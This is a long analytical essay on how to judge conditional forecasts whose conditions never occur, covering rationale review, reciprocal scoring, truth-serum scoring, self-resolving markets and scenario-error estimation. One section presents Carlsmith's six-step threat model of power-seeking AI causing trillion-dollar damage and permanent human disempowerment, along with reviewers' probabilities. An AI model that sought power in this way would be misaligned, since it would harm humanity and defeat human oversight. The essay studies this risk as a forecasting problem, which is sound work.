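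| Fit with theory | Do the links from condition to outcome agree with established theory? | She gives no links | Spy agencies have good reasons to keep their tools secret |
| Fit with statistics | Do the links agree with known patterns in the data? | She gives no links | Records of past thefts could support or undermine his "one in four" |
| Further implications | Does the argument imply anything else that we can observe? | Only that attacks will grow anyway | Attacks should rise when criminals get a strong model without safeguards by any route |

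Ana's failure on compatibility is easy to miss because her assumption about safeguards is reasonable if there is no theft. But a thief running a private copy can remove them. Her mistake is a practical case of the problem Goodman raised with the unlit match, about which facts a judge may keep. Forecasters are especially likely to make this mistake if they adapt a rationale they wrote for the unconditional question.

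The test of further implications is the most useful for a branch that never occurs, because it gives the reviewer something to observe. Even if nobody steals a model, a company might release a powerful one that anybody can run. If attacks don't increase afterwards, Ben was probably wrong to double the risk. His claim about spy agencies would still be untested.

These tests are better at exposing weak arguments than at checking numbers. Another forecaster could copy Ben's rationale but assume that criminals have a one in two chance of getting the model and that getting it would quadruple the risk from 20% to 80%. The forecast would then be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%, twice Ben's figure, and it would pass most of the tests just as well.

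### Building the imagined history

A reviewer also needs a way to work out what would have happened in the branch. Hendrickson's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008) offers intelligence analysts a procedure with twenty principles in three stages.

The analyst begins with the back story, which explains how the condition comes about. A good back story is short, starts with a fairly probable event and needs few independent changes to history. The analyst prefers one back story to another if it is better on more of these counts than it is worse.

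The analyst next goes through, in date order, the events they would expect between the condition and the outcome even without the condition. For each event, they compare its original probability with its probability given the condition and the events already kept. An event stays in the history if the condition does not lower its probability, or lowers it but leaves it probable enough, which Hendrickson takes to mean at least above 50%. The analyst then adds any new events that the condition would cause.

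The analyst turns to outcomes only after this, by listing the sequences of events that fit the history so far and seeing how often each outcome appears. Hendrickson warns that beginners tend to start with this step.

The middle stage shows that Ana's rationale is flawed because she never works out how a theft would change each thing she lists. AI would get better at hacking, and companies would be slow to fix security holes, with or without a theft. But the labs' safeguards would be much less likely to stop criminals who had the stolen model. The same stage shows that Ben doesn't consider that a theft might lower the risk by frightening governments into making companies fix their security holes.

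The first stage needs adjusting for forecasts, though. An analyst who chose the most plausible back story would probably pick the spy agency and arrive at 20%, ignoring the one-in-four chance that criminals get the model. A conditional probability has to cover every way the condition could come about, weighted by how likely each is. Choosing one story makes more sense for the strategic planning Hendrickson had in mind.

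Hendrickson also warns against joining "if" sentences into a chain. His example is Reinhard Gehlen, who helped run Nazi intelligence on the Eastern Front and later worked with the West. If Gehlen had not been a Nazi, he would not have had that job. If he had not had that job, he would not have supported NATO after the war. It doesn't follow that if he had not been a Nazi, he would not have supported NATO, because the sentence about the job describes a case in which he was still a Nazi but did other work. Avoiding this mistake requires making each link conditional on everything before it.

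### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a chain of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. He broke the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. Open Philanthropy then published reviews by twelve people, most of whom gave their own probabilities. In 2023, superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment also gave theirs. The table includes two of the twelve reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

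| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
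| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall probability stated | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith multiplied his six numbers to get about 5%. By his own estimates, the 40% for the fifth step has only a 13.5% chance of ever applying, because the first four steps have to happen first. If the chain stops earlier, only the reasoning is left to judge. (The last step would be hard to score in any case, since it is largely a question about what makes the future valuable.)

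The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares). The reviews didn't produce a consensus, but the estimates for the separate steps show where people disagree. Multiplying Kokotajlo's six answers gives about two million times the product of Thorstad's. A factor of 750 comes from the step about how hard it is to build safe systems, and a factor of 190 from the step about humanity losing power. They almost agree on when the technology will arrive, so debating timelines would do little to resolve their disagreement.

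Thorstad's review had asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. Five years later, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examined the leading defences of this claim and argued that none establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

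Estimating each step separately can also reveal disagreements that matching totals hide. The reviewer David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that the technology would exist by 2070 and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage once the earlier steps had happened. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two steps. If the technology arrives, Wallace's other answers imply a risk of about 17% (he gave no figure for the last step), while the engineer's imply 2.5%.

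In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which step he had reconsidered. Doubling the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would raise the total as much as doubling the 40% for humanity losing power, but the two changes would need very different arguments. He had already warned that his numbers were unstable. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

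### Do people really assume the earlier steps?

Several reviewers thought that splitting the forecast into a chain of steps pushed the overall probability down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". A forecaster may write "given the previous steps" but fail to imagine how much they would have learned if those steps had happened.

Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with an even chance of each. If it is hard, each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. The first step therefore has a 50% chance overall. Once it has happened, control is probably hard, so the second step should get 82%. The remaining steps should get 89%, 90% and 90%, for a total of 30%. A forecaster who forgets to update and gives all five steps 50% gets a total of 3%, about a tenth of the correct figure.

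Carlsmith discusses this bias along with two others. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total, and the catastrophe could also happen without all six steps. He accepts that the second of these makes his total a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. But a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. In reply to the general objection, he says that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many conditions.

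He also rewrote the argument. A version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, again came to about 5%, as did versions worded in terms of humanity avoiding disaster. He admits that this is weak protection, because he was already used to thinking about the original six steps.

The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular forecaster has updated properly. Reviewers can do a simple check by asking for a direct estimate of the whole chain and comparing it with the product of the step probabilities. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he stated. Part of the gap may come from routes to catastrophe outside the six steps, so a reviewer would have to ask him what explains it. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether their direct estimate differed from the product. Reviewers could also ask what the forecaster would have learned from each earlier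 step, and be suspicious of a rationale for step five that would read the same if steps three and four had never happened.

Soares objected to the whole layout. He thought survival required many things to go right, so the argument should list the steps to survival instead of the steps to catastrophe. Eli Lifland, who gave 30%, similarly thought that focusing on avoiding catastrophe led people to underestimate the risk. A reviewer who accepts a forecaster's list of steps may therefore have accepted the most questionable part of the argument.

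### Do accurate forecasters write better rationales?

Reviewers need some evidence that the features they reward in a rationale are associated with accuracy. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) ranked 2,284 GJ Open forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the rationales of the top 500 with those of the bottom 500.

The top group's rationales averaged 69 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the bottom group's 47. In the top group, 18.5% of rationales had at least 100 tokens, compared with 8.3% in the bottom group. The better forecasters also expressed more uncertainty, used less emotional language and quoted outside sources more often. They wrote more about the past, although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In 2021, Christopher Karvetski, Tetlock and others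 also reported that top forecasters wrote more about the past, compared the question with similar cases more often and gave more weight to conflicting views.

Zong and colleagues then trained programs to recognise good forecasters from their writing alone. The programs were right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the top thousand forecasters from the bottom thousand was harder, because these groups include more average forecasters, and the best program was right 65% of the time. The programs used all of a person's rationales together, so they would presumably do worse with only one.

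These clues probably would not work for unrealised branches. Ana could add three news articles, a history of cyberattacks and several uses of "it seems likely" without discussing the theft. Her rationale would then look much more like a top forecaster's, but it would still be about the wrong question. Length may also reflect effort, and forecasters have less reason to put effort into a branch that will probably never count. Rationales that draw on the past are also harder to write well when the condition has no close precedent.

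### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more rationales than people can. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues ran AI forecasters on 1,417 questions from October 2025 and built a stronger forecaster for comparison. Its Brier score was 0.119, against 0.130 for the best ordinary forecaster, which used Claude Opus 4.6. They then had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank ten features of good reasoning by how prominent they were in each rationale. The features came from a training programme that had improved human forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 12% in an earlier randomised trial.

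The forecasters differed most in how they handled the possibility of being wrong. Asking why the forecast might fail was among the three most prominent features in 37.8% of the stronger forecaster's rationales and 9.5% of the Opus forecaster's. Considering other perspectives was among the top three in 20.3% and 5.1%, respectively.

These gaps are large for a modest improvement in accuracy, and part of them may come from layout. The stronger forecaster's rationales had a structure that the others lacked, and human experts decided that this made the comparison unrealistic for two of the ten features. The link with accuracy is also absent lower down the table. A forecaster using GPT-5.4 was less accurate than one using Gemini, but its rationales addressed why it might be wrong slightly more often (6.8% against 4.3%), so a grader who rewarded this would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

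Liptay and colleagues also had expert human forecasters read the Opus forecaster's reasoning on 130 questions where it had done badly, judged against either the outcome or the stronger forecaster. The experts found significant reasoning errors on 24 of them. One question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new national strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of 2025. The Opus forecaster said 72%, relying on the union president's threat that there would be "no going back". He had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet again before deciding. The forecaster had read this but left it out of its final reasoning, and no such strike took place.

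A careful reviewer could have found that mistake on the day of the forecast by comparing the rationale with its source. The same check would work on a branch that never occurs.

But the experts had help knowing where to look, because the forecasts they reviewed were chosen because they had gone badly. Even so, they found no serious error in more than four fifths of them. Some of those were presumably good forecasts of surprising events. The experts didn't review successful forecasts, so nobody knows how often the forecaster was right for a bad reason. The questions were also all unconditional, and Liptay and colleagues leave conditional ones to future work.

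### Reviewing after the condition has failed

A reviewer who waits until the condition fails faces hindsight bias, which Hendrickson defines as the tendency to see past events as more probable than they were, or even as inevitable. In the theft example, a reviewer in 2029 knows that nobody stole a model, and may conclude that the labs' security was always too good for spies and that only a corrupt employee selling to criminals could have stolen one. If the reviewer therefore gives criminals a three in four chance of being the thieves, Ben's method produces 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35%. The reviewer would then think Ben naive and Ana wise, even though she gave no reason for her 35%.

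Hindsight also interferes with the middle stage of Hendrickson's procedure, where the reviewer needs each event's original probability. An event that has happened tends to look inevitable, so the reviewer is too ready to keep it in the imagined history. If a $10 billion attack happens in 2030 without any theft, the reviewer may also decide that Ben's 25% was far too low, even though the attack came in the other branch.

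Reviewing every rationale while the condition is still open avoids most of this. The organiser can record the grades and the reasons for them, then leave them alone. Carlsmith's reviewers gave their opinions more than forty years before his deadline, so nobody can accuse them of knowing how the story ends. Early review costs more, because somebody has to read the rationales for both branches, but the extra grades are useful. When one branch occurs, the organiser can check whether its highly graded rationales came with accurate forecasts. If they didn't, the grades on the other branch deserve little trust. (If they did, the result still comes mostly from the likelier, quieter branches.)

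If nobody reviewed the rationale before the condition failed, saved evidence can help a later reviewer. Liptay and colleagues gave their AI forecasters a frozen collection of web pages so that they could research old questions without seeing what happened next. A language model could review an old rationale in the same way if its training data ended before the condition failed. This requirement rules out some models. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the outcomes.

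### A good argument from a false model

Early review cannot catch a mistake that the reviewer shares. The engineer who put the flood risk with open gates at 95% could write an excellent rationale, with accurate rainfall records, a clear account of how the gates might open and a paragraph on what could prove the forecast wrong. But if the engineer has overestimated the flow through an open gate, and the reviewers learned the same figure from the same textbook, they will approve it. Measurements from a similar dam would expose the error. Reviewers of a forecast about humanity losing power to AI have no similar case to measure, and Kokotajlo and Thorstad disagree about the general theories of how such systems behave.

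Reviewers with different theories are more likely to notice such a mistake, but they may not persuade anybody. When Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reviews, their arguments changed his mind very little. He suspected that they disagreed less about which considerations mattered than about how much weight to give each, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing. A written rationale may not show much of that skill. Ben and the forecaster who copied his rationale but said 50% wrote down the same considerations, so a reviewer who reads both rationales can't tell which of them weighed those considerations better.

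## Can other people's forecasts stand in for the missing outcome?

A forecaster's number reflects how they weighed the considerations, even when their written reasons don't. If the condition never occurs and there is no outcome to check, an organiser can still compare that number with other people's forecasts on the same conditional question.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues turned this into a contest in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Both teams answer the same question, such as how many people would die in an epidemic if the government ordered everybody to wear masks. Each forecaster tries to predict the median of the other team's answers, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in,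 whether or not the government ever orders masks. Forecasters therefore have as much reason to work on a question whose condition has a 0.5% chance of occurring as on any other.

### Why would anyone try to be right?

Forecasters paid to match each other's answers don't necessarily have to be accurate. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million by serious modelling. They win only if all three give the same answer. If each expects the others to say 0, none of them gains by researching the question.

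To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. Then the only way to match the diligent forecaster is to do the work too. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people naturally choose when they need to agree but can't communicate. But if careful people reach different answers, a forecaster has to guess which one the other team will reach.

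A forecaster may also hold back information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That figure is a little optimistic, because the person who finds the article still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers, so the organiser should keep team membership secret.

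### Oil prices and Covid policies

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One randomly chosen group heard that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. A second group heard that the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win the same prizes in a lottery.

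The researchers scored each person's error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 for people paid to match the outcomes, −0.52 for those paid to match the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, those paid to match the outcomes did slightly better than those paid to match the panel (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

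These results are encouraging, because forecasts on an unrealised branch would otherwise get no score at all, like the lottery group's. However, the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing to match the actual outcomes, so the participants were predicting the answers of people who had good reason to be accurate. On a branch that never occurs, the panel would have only other forecasts to match.

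The second study came closer to this problem because nobody would ever observe the outcomes of most of the policies it covered. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks estimating US Covid deaths, first without any sudden change in policy and then under each of thirteen policies. Eleven were single measures, such as closing schools or offering a $20 billion prize for a vaccine, and two were packages of measures. The forecasters had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and that nothing else changed at first, so these were interventional forecasts.

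The two teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.85 for 2021, for which they assessed only five of the policies. The forecasters thought a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since the package should obviously save more lives than any one of its parts.

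The forecasts without a change in policy were easier to check, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the US reported nearly 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the US had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September, already above the forecasters' 95th percentile of 300,000. The error for 2020 was more than twice the largest effect the forecasters expected from any policy. A forecaster who said 379,000 would have been right, but would probably have won a smaller bonus than one who said 280,000.

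The estimated effects could still be accurate if the forecasts with and without each policy were too low by the same amount. Later research gives a rough check. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from bottom, and a study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters also ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, and several later studies found only weak evidence for it. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many actual American orders.

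In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and that the difference between their answers and their beliefs averaged 15%. Karger and colleagues call this minimal, but 15% of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, about the size of the largest policy effect. This difference would do little harm if the forecasters shifted all their answers together. Seven people also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

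### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a score that avoids this. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of forecasters will say a theft of model weights would make a major cyberattack much more likely, and 30% actually say so. Those who say so score ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The 70% who disagree score ln(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted. Forecasters also receive a separate score for how accurately they predicted the split.

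This works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes a theft would matter usually expects that belief to be more common than others in the group expect, and so expects an honest answer to score well. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, the incentive to answer honestly weakens when everyone already knows how opinion is divided or when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely with AI risk, because the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts is well known, and two people can agree that "no aligned AGI" would lower the risk while imagining very different worlds.

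*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method scores each answer by how much it helps an expert predict the other participants' answers. The paper proves that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Methods like these can encourage forecasters to report what they believe would follow from a condition that never occurs, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

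### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a sequence as the standard. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. Forecasters then earn money for having moved the market towards the final forecast:

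Score = r × ln(q / previous q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − previous q))

Here q is the forecaster's probability, "previous q" is the probability before it, and r is the final probability. A forecaster who raises the probability from 20% to 30% scores about 0.08 if the market closes at 40% and loses about 0.03 if it closes at 20%. A forecaster who repeats the previous probability scores zero.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so their forecast is a reasonable substitute for the outcome. But an earlier forecaster could try to mislead them. The market therefore pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and scores only those who came well before the end. If enough new information arrives in between, a false report influences the final forecast too little to be worth making.

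Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if, among other things, the forecasters are perfectly rational, would all agree if they had the same information, and have private information that is independent given the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design the clearest picture its author has seen of a possible solution to a similar problem, but raises concerns about the assumption that everyone would agree given the same information. It also objects that traders may care about the outcome or influence it, and that the last trader is extremely powerful.

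Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step, but no test of their market with human forecasters seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market was right 75% of the time, but this doesn't support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected actual results to decide their payments. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a different design, in which traders can submit evidence and the market settles on that evidence instead of the final forecast.

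### Two teams with the same textbook

In the flood example, suppose two teams of engineers rely on the same faulty textbook and all put the risk with the gates open at 95%, when the true risk is 20%. Both teams' medians are 95%, so every engineer's reciprocal scoring penalty is zero. The gates stay shut, and nobody discovers the mistake.

Suppose one engineer has measured the flow at a similar dam and correctly believes the figure is 20%. Reporting 20% would bring a penalty of (0.95 − 0.20)², or about 0.56, so an engineer who cares only about the score will say 95% and not mention the measurement. If the gates could open and the organiser used the ordinary Brier score, the engineer would expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.72 for saying 95%.

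A self-resolving market might do no better, because the last forecaster has probably read the same textbook. The truth serum could reward the dissenting engineer if more people shared the engineer's opinion than the group predicted, but it would reward a surprisingly popular mistake in the same way. If everyone in the group gives the same wrong answer and expects the others to give it too, each person scores ln(1/1), or zero, so the method doesn't penalize the error.

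Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's research gives an independent estimate centred on the truth, which rules out shared errors. If every estimate were 100,000 deaths too low, the forecasters would have the same incentives and win the same prizes.

### Which group should set the standard?

Suppose we score forecasts of extinction risk by their squared distance from one of two averages in the survey by McCaslin and colleagues, the superforecasters' 0.25% or the experts' 16.8%. A forecaster who says 4% is 3.75 percentage points from the superforecasters and 12.8 from the experts, so the penalty is nearly twelve times as large if the experts are the reference group. A forecaster who says 15% would receive a far larger penalty if the superforecasters were the reference group.

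Combining the groups doesn't solve the problem, because the median can depend on how many people are in each group. If all eleven experts in the survey gave higher figures than all eight superforecasters, the combined median would be an expert's answer, but with four fewer experts it would be a superforecaster's. Making each group a separate team would be worse, because superforecasters would then be paid for saying 16.8% and experts for saying 0.25%.

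Reciprocal scoring also relies on people reaching the same answer when they work hard at a question. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two sides still disagreed after eight weeks of work. Agreement is even harder to reach when people disagree about what a condition would mean.

One reason to choose the superforecasters is their good records. That makes sense for next month's oil price, but *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to distinguish reliable forecasters from lucky ones, and nobody has a record of 100 resolved questions about human extinction. The experts may know more about AI, but the researchers did not choose them at random. The scores will therefore reflect the organiser's choice of group as well as the forecasters' skill.

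The organiser could instead ask forecasters to predict each group's answers separately. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and suggested that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. A superforecaster who can predict the experts' conditional forecasts probably understands their position, which is useful to know but doesn't show which side is right.

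### When agreement is evidence

Defenders of these methods can reply that agreement between well-informed groups is evidence, though not proof. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores, but a forecast whose condition never occurs has no accuracy score.

Suppose two groups consider whether an arms treaty would have raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe, and the two answers seem equally likely beforehand. Each group has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that both are right and a 9% chance that both are wrong. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. But if both groups copied their answer from the same model, the probability stays at 70%.

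Groups that are kept apart can still make the same mistakes. The two Covid teams couldn't talk to each other, but their members drew on published epidemic models, medical papers and news stories available to both. Two AI forecasters trained on much of the same text could have a similar problem. Agreement is more convincing when groups use different evidence, for example if one team of engineers measures the flow at similar dams while another builds a scale model of the valley.

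An organiser can check whether two groups tend to be wrong in the same direction on questions that do get scored. If they do, their agreement about what would have happened under a condition that never occurred deserves less trust. Groups without this pattern may still share a mistake about unfamiliar conditions. For example, economists and AI engineers might make unrelated errors about next year's AI revenue, but both might wrongly assume that governments would enforce an arms treaty.

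## Can the missing branch be estimated or simulated?

A group that shares a mistake needs outside evidence to notice it. A judge can sometimes find that evidence in places where the condition was met, and use it to estimate what would have happened in the missing branch. Researchers can also test forecasters on games, then stop, alter and replay the games to see both branches.

Epidemiologists often need such estimates because officials ask them, for example, how many people will need hospital treatment if half the population gets vaccinated. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, note that people rely heavily on these "scenario projections" but rarely check them afterward. Actual conditions seldom match any scenario exactly. In one of their examples, an airline projects its earnings for travel growth of 2% and of 5%, and then travel grows by 3%.

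### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a model projects 100 hospital admissions in a town if 50% of people get vaccinated. Only 40% do, and the hospital admits 110 people. The projection looks good, since it is off by only 10. But suppose we somehow knew that there would have been only 60 admissions with 50% vaccinated. The model was then 40 too high, and it looked good only because the low vaccination rate added 50 admissions:

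projection − observation = (projection − what would have happened) + (what would have happened − observation)

100 − 110 = (100 − 60) + (60 − 110)

Howerton and Lessler call the error of 40 "model miscalibration" and attribute the remaining difference of 50 to "scenario deviation", meaning that the world didn't follow the scenario. They argue that model miscalibration matters more, because officials choose between policies by comparing projections across scenarios. A forecasting platform would avoid the issue by annulling the projection, but that reveals nothing about the model, so a judge who wants to evaluate the model has to estimate the 60.

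### How to estimate it

The easiest method is to score only the scenario that came closest to what happened. In 2023 Howerton and others used this method to evaluate the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects projections from several teams. They compared the vaccination rates in the scenarios with the real ones, and checked the hospital projections only where the two were similar. However, somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and a strict judge may have no scenarios left to score. A lenient judge will confuse the two kinds of error. For example, one who accepted the 50% scenario in the invented town would praise a model that was 40 admissions too high.

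A judge can also estimate the missing outcome from other towns. If each extra 10 percentage points of vaccination goes with 50 fewer admissions in similar towns, this town would have had about 60 admissions instead of 110. Howerton and Lessler say that Zeke Hausfather and others used a similar approach in 2020 to evaluate old climate projections, which are also conditional because they depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit. Suppose a model projects 1.2 degrees of warming if carbon dioxide rises by 100 parts per million, but it rises by only 75 and the world warms by 0.9 degrees. If warming is roughly proportional to the rise in carbon dioxide, a rise of 100 would have brought 1.2 degrees, so the model was right about how the climate responds, although its users overestimated emissions. Because there is only one planet to observe, the judge needs physics to justify assuming that warming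 is proportional.

Alternatively, a judge can estimate the model's error instead of the outcome. The modellers rerun their model for every town, using the vaccination rate the town reached, and see how the error varies with the rate. Suppose the model is 15 admissions too high in towns that reached 40% and 25 too high in towns that reached 44%. If the trend continues, it will be 40 too high at 50%. Extrapolating the error can work better than extrapolating the outcome when the outcome doesn't follow a simple trend. For example, herd immunity can make an epidemic shrink suddenly as vaccination rises, and a good epidemic model allows for that.

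However, the modellers have to rerun the model without using anything they have learned since their original projection. That would be very hard for a human forecaster, who can't forget how things turned out. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing in advance a simple stand-in for each model that gives the model's expected projection at any vaccination rate. An organiser could do something similar with people by asking for forecasts at several vaccination rates, say 30%, 40% and 50%, before anyone knows which will occur.

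### Fifty imaginary outbreaks

Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on simulated epidemics, where they could find out what would have happened. They created 50 locations and gave each one a random vaccination rate between 30% and 50%. Depending on the disease, each case would infect between two and three other people if nobody was immune. The projection models used the same basic equations as the simulated epidemics but had slightly wrong values for contagiousness and for how people mix. Each model projected the size of every epidemic at 30% and at 50% vaccination. The researchers then ran the simulated epidemics at both rates and compared the results with the projections.

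Scoring only the nearest scenario gave biased results at both vaccination rates. It sometimes showed almost no error for a poor projection and a large error for a nearly perfect one. The other methods did better. Extending the trend in the errors gave a spread of errors that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the true spread in 14 of 20 comparisons, each covering one model at one vaccination rate. Estimating the missing outcomes did so in 10 of the 20.

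These results are only moderately encouraging, because the test was easy in several ways. The projection models had nearly the right structure, and all the data were accurate. Vaccination rates were unrelated to how contagious the disease was. The scenarios were at the edges of the range that occurred, so the methods hardly had to extrapolate. Estimating the missing outcomes worked well only when the researchers supplied the true contagiousness in each location, which nobody would know in a real epidemic. A method that fails in half the comparisons under these conditions would probably do worse on a real policy.

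An imperfect estimate may still be good enough for comparing forecasters. If the judge estimates the missing outcome at 60 when the truth is 55, every forecaster's error will be off by the same 5 admissions, so two forecasters who said 80 and 100 will still be ranked correctly. The order could change only if the forecasts were on opposite sides of the truth, or close to it.

### Which AI questions qualify?

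These methods require a measurable condition, preferably on a continuous scale, that took different values across many places or groups. They don't work in the flood example because all 100 towns kept their gates shut. If some towns had opened their gates a little and others halfway, the judge could have estimated the effect of opening them fully, and might have discovered that the engineer who said 95% was wrong.

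Laws that only some US states adopt are a promising case. Suppose twenty states require companies to label AI-generated voices on the telephone, and forecasters have predicted each state's losses from telephone fraud with and without the law. These invented figures show the average losses per resident:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| States that adopted it | $40 | $30 |
| States that didn't | $20 | $20 |

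Comparing the changes in losses is more sensible than comparing the figures in the last column. States with a lot of fraud were more likely to adopt the law, just as labs with alarming test results were more likely to pause, so the last column makes the law appear to increase fraud. Losses fell by $10, or 25%, in the states with the law and stayed the same elsewhere.

The judge can then estimate what losses would have been if a state that didn't adopt the law had adopted it. If the law cuts losses by a quarter, they would have been $15. If it cuts them by a fixed $10, they would have been $10. A forecast of $15 would be exactly right under the first assumption and 50% too high under the second. Seeing how the law's effect varied among the adopting states would help the judge choose between the two estimates.

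The comparison would fail if telephone companies labelled AI voices nationwide to avoid running two systems. Losses would then fall in every state, and the law would seem to have had no effect. The same could easily happen with other AI laws, because AI companies sell the same product in many places. It might be easier to study conditions that affect single organisations, such as whether a hospital uses AI to read its scans or a school allows chatbots in homework.

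None of the eight 2030 conditions in FRI's study of conditional trees could be judged this way, because the outcome being forecast is human extinction. Even if a condition occurred in only some countries, all countries would share the same outcome. The method might help with an earlier link in a tree, such as whether an inspection rule reduces accidents at AI companies. But only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so there would be little variation to learn from.

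Howerton and Lessler recommend planning the evaluation when designing the scenarios, partly so that nobody can later choose the method that makes their own projections look best. They also accept that some useful scenarios will be impossible to evaluate.

### Rerunning history in a game

After a failure, US intelligence analysts often conclude that they would have avoided it if they had checked an assumption or considered another hypothesis. According to a procurement notice in SAM Daily (2017), there was little research on whether such conclusions about the missing branch are accurate. The notice was for *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research-funding body.

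IARPA wanted analysts to be better at saying how history would have differed if somebody had acted differently on a given date. Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA tested methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, where claims about what would have happened can be checked.

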